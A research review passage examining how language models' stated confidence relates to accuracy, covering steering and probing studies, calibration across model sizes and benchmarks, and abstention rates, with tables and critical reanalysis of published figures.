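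In Qwen, nearly all the highest-scoring components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads in the middle layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA and NQOpen shared nine of their top ten components.

Zhao and colleagues tested these results by ablation, which means disabling or replacing parts of the network. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$ on PopQA and NQOpen. They also replaced the output of single components at the last token with the output from the true-answer conversation. Several early MLP blocks in Llama had high scores but no effect when replaced alone, so they probably only pass signals on. Replacing the top ten components in Qwen together lowered $D$ by 8.5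 on PopQA, much less than the sum of their separate effects (20.3), so their effects overlap.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, which replaced the model's wrong answer with other kinds of answer, rules out the idea that these components detect errors and hide them.

| Replacement answer | Mean change in $D$ | Top-ten components in common with the main search |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | −8.50 | 10 |
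| Another accepted form of the true answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one lowered confidence by about as much as replacing it with another wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true". The experiment identifies the components that set the level of confidence, but it doesn't establish that they inflate confidence in wrong answers specifically, because the search excluded every question the model got right.

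The cases where the true answer raised $D$ seem to involve a separate mechanism. A search on those cases found components that were all outside the original top ten. Other parts of the network may therefore respond to the truth on some questions, or at least to an answer that is more familiar to the model.

### Lower confidence or better information?

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the confidence reports by changing the top ten components while the model stated its confidence. One method, mean ablation, replaces each component's output at the last token with its average output in the true-answer conversations. The other, steering, makes an adjustable change. It takes the average difference $v$ between the own-answer and true-answer conversations and subtracts a multiple of it from the component's output:

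$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v.$$

These averages come from the cases where confidence collapsed, so both methods push the model towards low confidence. The results on PopQA include:

| Model | Change | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| | Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| | Steering, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| | Steering, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.170 | 0.170 |
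| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| | Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| | Steering, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| | Steering, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Ablation reduced Llama's ECE by 97%. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, so the Brier score is the best evidence on whether the confidence reports also became informative.

Llama's baseline scores suggest that it got about a fifth of the questions right. If its confidence was 57 points too high at every level, the squared gap accounts for 0.325 of its Brier score of 0.495, and the remaining 0.170 is the variance of the outcomes at an accuracy of about 22%. A model with an accuracy of 20% to 22% would get a Brier score of 0.16 to 0.17 by always reporting that accuracy as its confidence. Llama scored 0.161 after ablation, so its confidence was then hardly more useful than a constant.

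Steering at 0.5 gave Llama a worse ECE than ablation but a better Brier score. Both interventions applied only while the model stated its confidence, so its answers were identical. Ablation had the lowest ECE, with almost no calibration error left. Its worse Brier score therefore almost certainly comes from lower resolution, meaning that the stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than it did under milder steering.

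Qwen's baseline accuracy was 17.0%, and its mean stated confidence was 66.1%. Always reporting 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141. Steering at 0.5 gave a lower score of 0.130, so the steered reports contained some information about which answers were right. The reports may have contained just as much before steering, since the baseline scores don't show how much accuracy varied with stated confidence. Steering at 0.8 gave an ECE and a Brier score of 0.170 each, which would count as a 65% improvement by ECE alone, but Qwen would get the same scores by reporting 0% for every answer.

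The gains were smaller on MMLU, where Qwen was right 62.5% of the time. Its best Brier score after steering was 0.263, worse than the 0.234 it would get by always reporting 62.5% confidence. Mean ablation was also unreliable, barely changing ECE for Llama on MMLU (0.171 to 0.166) or for Qwen2.5-7B on NQOpen (0.626 to 0.615).

Zhao and colleagues present the interventions mainly as evidence about the mechanism. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to graded answers, had a lower ECE than the best intervention in all four of their comparisons, even though the researchers used the test questions to pick the best steering strength. The experiments give good evidence that a few components control how high stated confidence is, but little evidence that changing those components helps a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

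### Confidence stored before the request

Zhao and colleagues changed activations only at the last token, so their experiment does not show where in the text the confidence signal first appears. Kumaran and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 27B, then repeated the main experiments in Qwen2.5-7B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then the request for a confidence class. Activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so those at the line break cannot reflect the request.

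Changing those activations nevertheless changed the stated confidence. The researchers computed a steering direction from 50 correct answers, 25 with the highest confidence and 25 with the lowest. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. This effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

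In another test, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. They conclude that the model computes confidence as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it later. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with weaker steering effects. These findings fit Zhao and colleagues' results if the late components in that study turn the stored signal into a number.

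The two groups disagree more about what the signal means. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, because it contains information that token probabilities don't. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%.

That extra 38% is variation in the model's stated confidence, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Even if stated confidence draws on a richer evaluation, it was no better than log-probability at identifying errors.

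### Directions for accuracy and for confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes the strongest claim that small models contain the information but don't report it, calling miscalibration "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Miao and Ungar tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Miao and Ungar's first probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that did not mention confidence. On test questions, it explained up to 55% of the variation for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, and explained up to 85%. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar infer that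 the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

The first result is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model contains information about its accuracy. But the probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, so it estimates how hard a question is for the model and gives the same estimate whether a particular attempt turns out right or wrong.

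Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence that stated confidence does not depend on this information. If two probes read different activations that rise and fall together, their weights can be exactly perpendicular while their predictions are strongly correlated. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random ones. When they computed each direction by subtracting average activations, the similarity reached 0.26 under the rating-only prompt, so the separation depends partly on the method.

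A third prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, and the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to the process of solving the problem. However, this prompt asks for the rating first, and they say they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model had started reasoning. The cause is more likely something in the instructions.

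Steering with a direction computed from the base model also lowered the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 87.8% to 11.4%. The model's stated confidence can therefore still be lowered after instruction tuning, but a lower average does not show which answers are wrong.

Their proposed correction uses the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then sets the steering strength that should make the model state that figure. On the MATH benchmark, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These models appear to be the base versions, whose unsteered confidence on MATH averaged 45% to 66%, so the result may not carry over to instruction-tuned models that report 95% for nearly everything.

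The information in the corrected figures comes from the probe, which was trained on graded answers, so a developer could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate directly. The method shows that the activations contain an estimate of difficulty, but it does not make the model better at reporting that estimate on its own.

The amount of doubt a model reports also depends on the format of the report. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it answered in words. The model could therefore express in words some of the doubt that was missing from its numbers.

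### How far confidence depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, trace overconfidence to what they call answer-independence, meaning that a model's stated confidence takes little account of the answer it has just given. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to each confidence value after a right answer ($P$) and after a wrong answer to the same question ($Q$). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

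$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and for most questions it was close to zero.

*ADVICE* fine-tunes the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. One term in the training loss increases the divergence between the confidence distributions for the two answers. Another pushes confidence in the right answer above confidence in the wrong one by a margin, and a third constrains the sum of the two. For Gemma-2-9B, this training cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.219 to 0.062 without reducing accuracy. The method trains the model to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than only lowering its confidence, but a lower ECE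 alone does not prove that it succeeded.

Confidence depends on the answer, but barely on whether a plausible answer is true, so "answer-independence" is too strong a name for the problem. When Kumaran and colleagues prevented all later tokens from reading the answer, Gemma 3 27B's confidence class changed in 70% of cases. In Zhao and colleagues' control experiment, every substitute answer sharply lowered Qwen2.5-3B's confidence. Kim and Kang's models were also far less confident in answers to the wrong question than in plausible mistakes. These results agree with those of Seo and colleagues on the narrower point that confidence barely tracks whether a plausible answer is true.

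### Answer logits and the decision to abstain

The logits of the possible answers are a more direct internal signal and can be read without a probe. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested what these logits represent by giving Qwen2.5-7B simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two patches had higher contrast. They controlled the strength of the evidence in each image and measured the difference between the logits of the two answers.

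If this difference reflects the evidence the model extracted from the image, it should predict errors even among equally difficult images, and it did in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the size of the difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the strength of the evidence in the image. As the evidence in the image became stronger, the difference grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones. This is expected because a model should get an easy image wrong only when its internal evidence falls just on the wrong side of the boundary.

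A small model can therefore have accurate information about its individual errors, but these errors come from noise in reading an image. When a model has learned a misconception, the wrong answer could have a much higher logit than the right one.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use such signals to decide when not to answer. They recorded confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

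Gemma abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. This supports a causal link between confidence and abstention, but part of the effect follows from how the steering direction was built. The direction is based on a ranking of questions by confidence in the best answer minus confidence in the option to abstain, so steering towards high confidence should reduce abstention almost by definition.

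In earlier work, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after controlling for token confidence, although it was worse at predicting correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with a two-stage test. A model answered and stated its confidence, and only later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, including Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence classes predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token confidence usually predicted both about equally well.

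A model that withheld every answer below some level of stated confidence would show the same difference. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. This weakens the earlier claim that the extra signal in stated confidence is a sophisticated evaluation of answer quality. The signal may be closer to a readiness to commit to the answer, which would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-3B was much more confident in its own wrong answers than in the alternatives. Neither study of abstention on factual questions tested a small model, so it is unknown whether one that states 95% confidence in almost everything would still decline its weakest answers if given the option.

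## Stated confidence in models of different sizes

Larger language models usually have lower calibration error than smaller ones, mostly because they answer more questions correctly. Their stated confidence changes little with size. The clearest evidence for small models comes from Shen, who tested eleven of them on the same questions.

### Shen's comparison of eleven models

Shen tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama (3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, 3.1 at 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) families. Shen ran compressed versions on a MacBook Air with 32 GB of memory, using greedy decoding, and used a single prompt to get both an answer letter and a whole-number confidence. Shen set aside 200 questions each from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA to fit corrections and deferral thresholds, and tested the models on the remaining 1,271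 and 617 questions, respectively.

Ten of the models gave a usable confidence value more than 99% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B followed the requested format in only 27.7% of its replies, though a more lenient parser could recover a confidence value from 71.6% of all its replies. The model's calibration scores therefore leave out more than a quarter of its answers.

Before running any model, Shen found a flaw in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The right option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always answered A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which cut that program's score to 24.8%.

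The flaw would have distorted calibration as well as accuracy. If a model always chose A with 95% confidence, its ECE would be 0.05 on the original version and 0.70 on the shuffled one. Any study that uses the original order makes models that tend to choose the first option look better than they are. On the shuffled questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% right, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing. The model seems to have favored the misconceptions among the wrong options.

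### Accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence

Shen's results for the Qwen2.5 series, before any correction, were:

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
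| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all eleven models on both benchmarks. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy is closer to this level, not because they express more doubt. This result is consistent with the ceiling rates above 90% that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

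The table allows a rough check of this explanation. ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence. It is also a close estimate when nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the sum rises from 85.5% to 91.4% on TruthfulQA and from 83.4% to 94.1% on ARC. Accuracy rises by more than 55 points on both benchmarks, while mean confidence probably rises by 6 to 11.

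Shen writes that ECE falls as accuracy rises, which is true for 15 of the 16 steps from one size to the next within a family. The exception is on ARC, where Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter model but had a slightly higher ECE. Its accuracy and ECE sum to 97.9%, about 10 points more than for the smaller model, so its confidence seems to have risen faster than its accuracy.

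Discrimination improved less consistently than calibration as models grew. In the Qwen2.5 series, AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.63 and 0.66. In the Llama models, it stayed between 0.468 and 0.538 at every size. Gemma 3 improved from 0.489 to 0.640 on TruthfulQA but did not improve on ARC.

Even the largest Qwen model's advantage depends partly on the prompt. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a reworded prompt on Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Median confidence was still 0.90 to 0.95, although accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. But AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.58 for all three models, so Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.629 to 0.58 or lower.

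### Why easy benchmarks make larger models look calibrated

Gemma 3 12B's ECE was 0.068 on ARC but 0.262 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 22 points lower, at 67.1%. The 19-point rise in ECE nearly matches the fall in accuracy, which is what happens when a model's confidence hardly responds to a change in difficulty. But its AUROC rose from close to chance on ARC to 0.640 on TruthfulQA. Judged by ECE alone, the model's confidence would seem more trustworthy on ARC, where it was almost useless for finding errors.

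A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. Four of the 22 combinations in Shen's study have an accuracy between 60% and 70%:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B on ARC | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |

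The 12-billion-parameter model had the highest ECE of the four and the 1.5-billion-parameter model the lowest. At this level of accuracy, larger size did not improve calibration. The two larger models had better discrimination, although the difference between the benchmarks could explain some of that. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues that comparisons of language models' calibration should control for accuracy.

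### Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Michael and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 alongside nine commercial and DeepSeek models. Four of their question sets are ordinary tests of true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), school science (SciQ), reading comprehension (SAT-EN) and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam (LSAT-AR). In HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them false. In LifeEval, the models predicted a person's age at death from sex and minimum age, then gave the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables.

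| Question set | 8B accuracy | 8B confidence | 8B ECE | 70B accuracy | 70B confidence | 70B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 91.1% | 94.5% | 0.05 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.04 |
| SAT-EN | 83.8% | 85.5% | 0.12 | 91.9% | 85.8% | 0.10 |
| BoolQ | 69.3% | 86.0% | 0.17 | 78.6% | 90.6% | 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR | 33.7% | 88.8% | 0.57 | 38.4% | 89.5% | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | 52.1% | 71.2% | 0.20 | 52.1% | 63.7% | 0.14 |
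| LifeEval | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.14 | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.19 |

On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the two models' average confidence differed by less than one point. The larger model had a lower ECE because it got more questions right. On SAT-EN, the smaller model was slightly overconfident, while the larger one was underconfident by 6 points.

The last two rows are more informative because accuracy was fixed in HaluEval and could not rise much in LifeEval, where even perfect predictions would have averaged 56.8%. The larger model was less overconfident in HaluEval but more overconfident in LifeEval, so these tests do not show a consistent benefit from size alone.

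LifeEval also measures how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to question difficulty. A slope near 1 means confidence hardly falls as questions get harder. The slope was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter one, but averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

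Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, 9.9% of the smaller Llama's and 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Claude's slope was still only 0.18, so memorisation cannot account for the whole difference. The reasoning models probably also differ from the Llamas in size and in much of their training, so the study does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

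A reasoning model can have a low ECE because it is accurate, even when it states very high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 stated 99.7% confidence on the LSAT-AR puzzles, 11 points more than the smaller Llama, but its ECE was only 0.05 because it solved 95.3% of them. These results cover only the 86 puzzles left after the researchers removed those that at least one model had failed to answer in a readable form.

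### Free answers and lists of options

The same pattern appears when models have to produce an answer without options. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. The results for the two sizes of Llama 3 were:

| Question set | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE | 70B accuracy | 70B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4.8% | 0.810 | 12.7% | 0.760 |
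| FaVIQ | 30.9% | 0.587 | 45.0% | 0.463 |
| TriviaQA | 67.4% | 0.221 | 82.9% | 0.070 |

In all six cases, accuracy and ECE add up to between 86% and 91%, so confidence seems to have been about the same for both models on all three question sets, even though accuracy ranged from 5% to 83%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with obscure answers, the larger model was nearly as overconfident as the smaller one.

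Chhikara then gave the models four options, the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA fell from 0.799 to 0.367, mostly because the options made the questions easier. Its accuracy rose from 5.6% to 44.6%, where guessing at random would already give 25%, and accuracy plus ECE fell by only about 4 points.

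### Large commercial models

Some large models lower their stated confidence on hard questions. The ConfidenceBench test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that are almost impossible for a model to determine, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On the last group, the models tended to report 25%, the value given in the prompt for a random guess. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its more confident answers were right more often.

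The 15 models, none of which is a small open-weight model, had Brier scores ranging from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each generation, the larger model had a better (lower) score than the smaller one. A person who spent one minute on each question, with internet access, scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so some of this benefit from size has nothing to do with confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always reporting that figure. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. At the other extreme, Flash-Lite scored worse than the 0.25 that any model can get by always reporting 50%, which low accuracy alone cannot explain. It also scored worse than Google's older 2.5 models, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

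In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of a country's people with high blood pressure. For each estimate, the models also had to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time. Developers do not publish the sizes of most of these models, so the researchers inferred them from product tiers.

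Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy probably explains much of the difference, because Opus's estimates were off by a median of about 23% and Haiku's by about 90%. Letting the models reason longer made no consistent difference. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high.

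### Medical images

Larger models may be no better calibrated than smaller ones if their confidence rises as fast as their accuracy. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* for models that answer questions about X-rays and other scans. They mainly measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers, so their results are not directly comparable with Shen's.

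| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.304 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.220 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.192 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.218 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.206 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.279 |

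Accuracy and confidence both rose by about 9 points from the smallest to the largest Qwen model, so the gap between them stayed about the same. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy rose by 4 points and confidence by 11. The largest InternVL3 model was less accurate than the one with 8 billion parameters.

Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next size up on three groupings of the questions, using a version of ECE with equal-mass bins. Calibration improved in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worsened in 7, but the average calibration error rose by 0.012. On average, the steps from 2 to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference (−0.002), while those to more than 30 billion raised the error by 0.022. The 15 comparisons reuse the same eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate tests, but they show that a larger model can be worse calibrated when its accuracy barely improves.

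### Small models trained to reason at length

Training a small model to write out long chains of reasoning can make it more accurate on difficult problems without adding parameters. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares three 14-billion-parameter models derived from Qwen2.5-14B. The first is the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The second, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, learned mostly from reasoning written by a much larger DeepSeek model. The third, DeepCoder-14B, is the distilled model after further reinforcement learning on programming problems.

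| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |

On AIME, higher accuracy again accounts for most of the fall in ECE, but discrimination also improved, to an AUROC of 0.873, far above any in Shen's study. When a model works through a long calculation, the working may contain signs of whether the answer is right. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and on SimpleQA the reasoning models were no more accurate than the instruction-tuned model, had a higher ECE and showed almost the same discrimination.

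The distilled models and those trained with reinforcement learning were also much less likely to admit ignorance than the instruction-tuned models. On the factual tests SimpleQA and FreshQA, the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 questions unanswered, the distilled model 102 and DeepCoder 103. At 32 billion parameters, the number of unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 76 after distillation and to 63 after reinforcement learning. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 2.4% of the questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined, with an expected calibration error of 0.718. Its average confidence in these answers was therefore probably about 74%.

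Training on reasoning may not be the only cause. The distilled models started from the base version of Qwen2.5, so they never had the alignment training in which the instruction-tuned model may have learned to say "I don't know".

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings, including on factual questions where both kinds were about equally accurate. This conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' results on factual questions, perhaps partly because SimpleQA is difficult. Zeng and colleagues also found lower ECE on factual questions in the very large DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, so the harm they report may be limited to smaller models.

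Newer small models still report high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. Gemma 4 E2B, the most recent of the three, was released on 2 April 2026 and has 2.3 billion effective parameters, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026).

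The study also measured Qwen3-8B's calibration on 16 benchmarks. On eight sets of mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 59.3% and ECE 0.344. On the other eight sets, mostly factual questions, accuracy averaged 45.4% and ECE 0.469. Accuracy and ECE add up to 94% for mathematics and 92% for the other sets, so the model's confidence again appears to have been nearly the same on both, despite the 14-point difference in accuracy. AUROC was 0.719 on mathematics and 0.657 on the other sets.

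### How often models decline to answer

A model that states high confidence in every answer could still be useful if it declined the questions it was likely to get wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for two sizes of one open-weight family, both larger than the small models in Shen's study. The models were tested without web search on SimpleQA, which covers general facts, and PersonQA, which covers facts about people. The card gives the shares of questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly, and the rest were left unanswered.

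| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

The larger model gave fewer wrong answers on both tests, which OpenAI attributes to its greater world knowledge. But it was not consistently better at declining to answer. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the larger one gave a wrong answer 94% of the time on SimpleQA, compared with 98% for the smaller one. On PersonQA, the larger model did worse, at 70% compared with 63%.

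*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses the same measure for its hallucination rate and finds that more accurate models do not necessarily guess less. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy (39%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

Two small models that answer the same share of questions correctly can also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and gave false answers to 30%. Gemma declined fewer than 3% and gave false answers to 59%.

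The order of these two models reversed in Chhikara's SimpleQA test, where Gemma 2 9B left 33% of questions unanswered and Llama 3.1 8B left 19%. The smaller gpt-oss model varied even more, declining 2% of questions on SimpleQA, 31% on PersonQA and 56% in *KGHaluBench*. Researchers also count refusals differently, and Chhikara's category includes vague answers. A model's abstention rate on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another. Offering answer options can also remove abstention almost entirely. When Chhikara listed four possible answers to each SimpleQA question, Llama declined 0.1% of the questions and Gemma 1.8%.

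## Token probabilities and sampled answers in models of different sizes

Shen found that stated confidence barely changes with model size. Token probabilities and sampled answers can behave differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made an influential early claim that larger models are better calibrated, mainly about token probabilities in base models. The study tested four models that Anthropic had trained, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters.

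### Answer letters in Anthropic's base models

Each question labeled its options with letters, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in almost every case as the models grew, and it fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA.

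These results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also had the models judge their own free-text answers with P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, well below the 95% that small instruction-tuned models tend to state.

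Larger models were generally better at judging their own answers, but their mistakes were harder to spot. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

In a short test of models trained with RLHF, the probabilities assigned to answer letters looked badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely fixed this on three tests. The claim about size therefore doesn't apply to instruction-tuned models without this adjustment. It also doesn't apply to percentages that a model writes out.

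The size trend is also weak in newer base models. In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the larger base model had a slightly lower ECE in two families and a higher ECE in the third.

### Calibration over meanings

Letter probabilities don't help with free-text answers, because a model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead measure confidence in an answer's meaning. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

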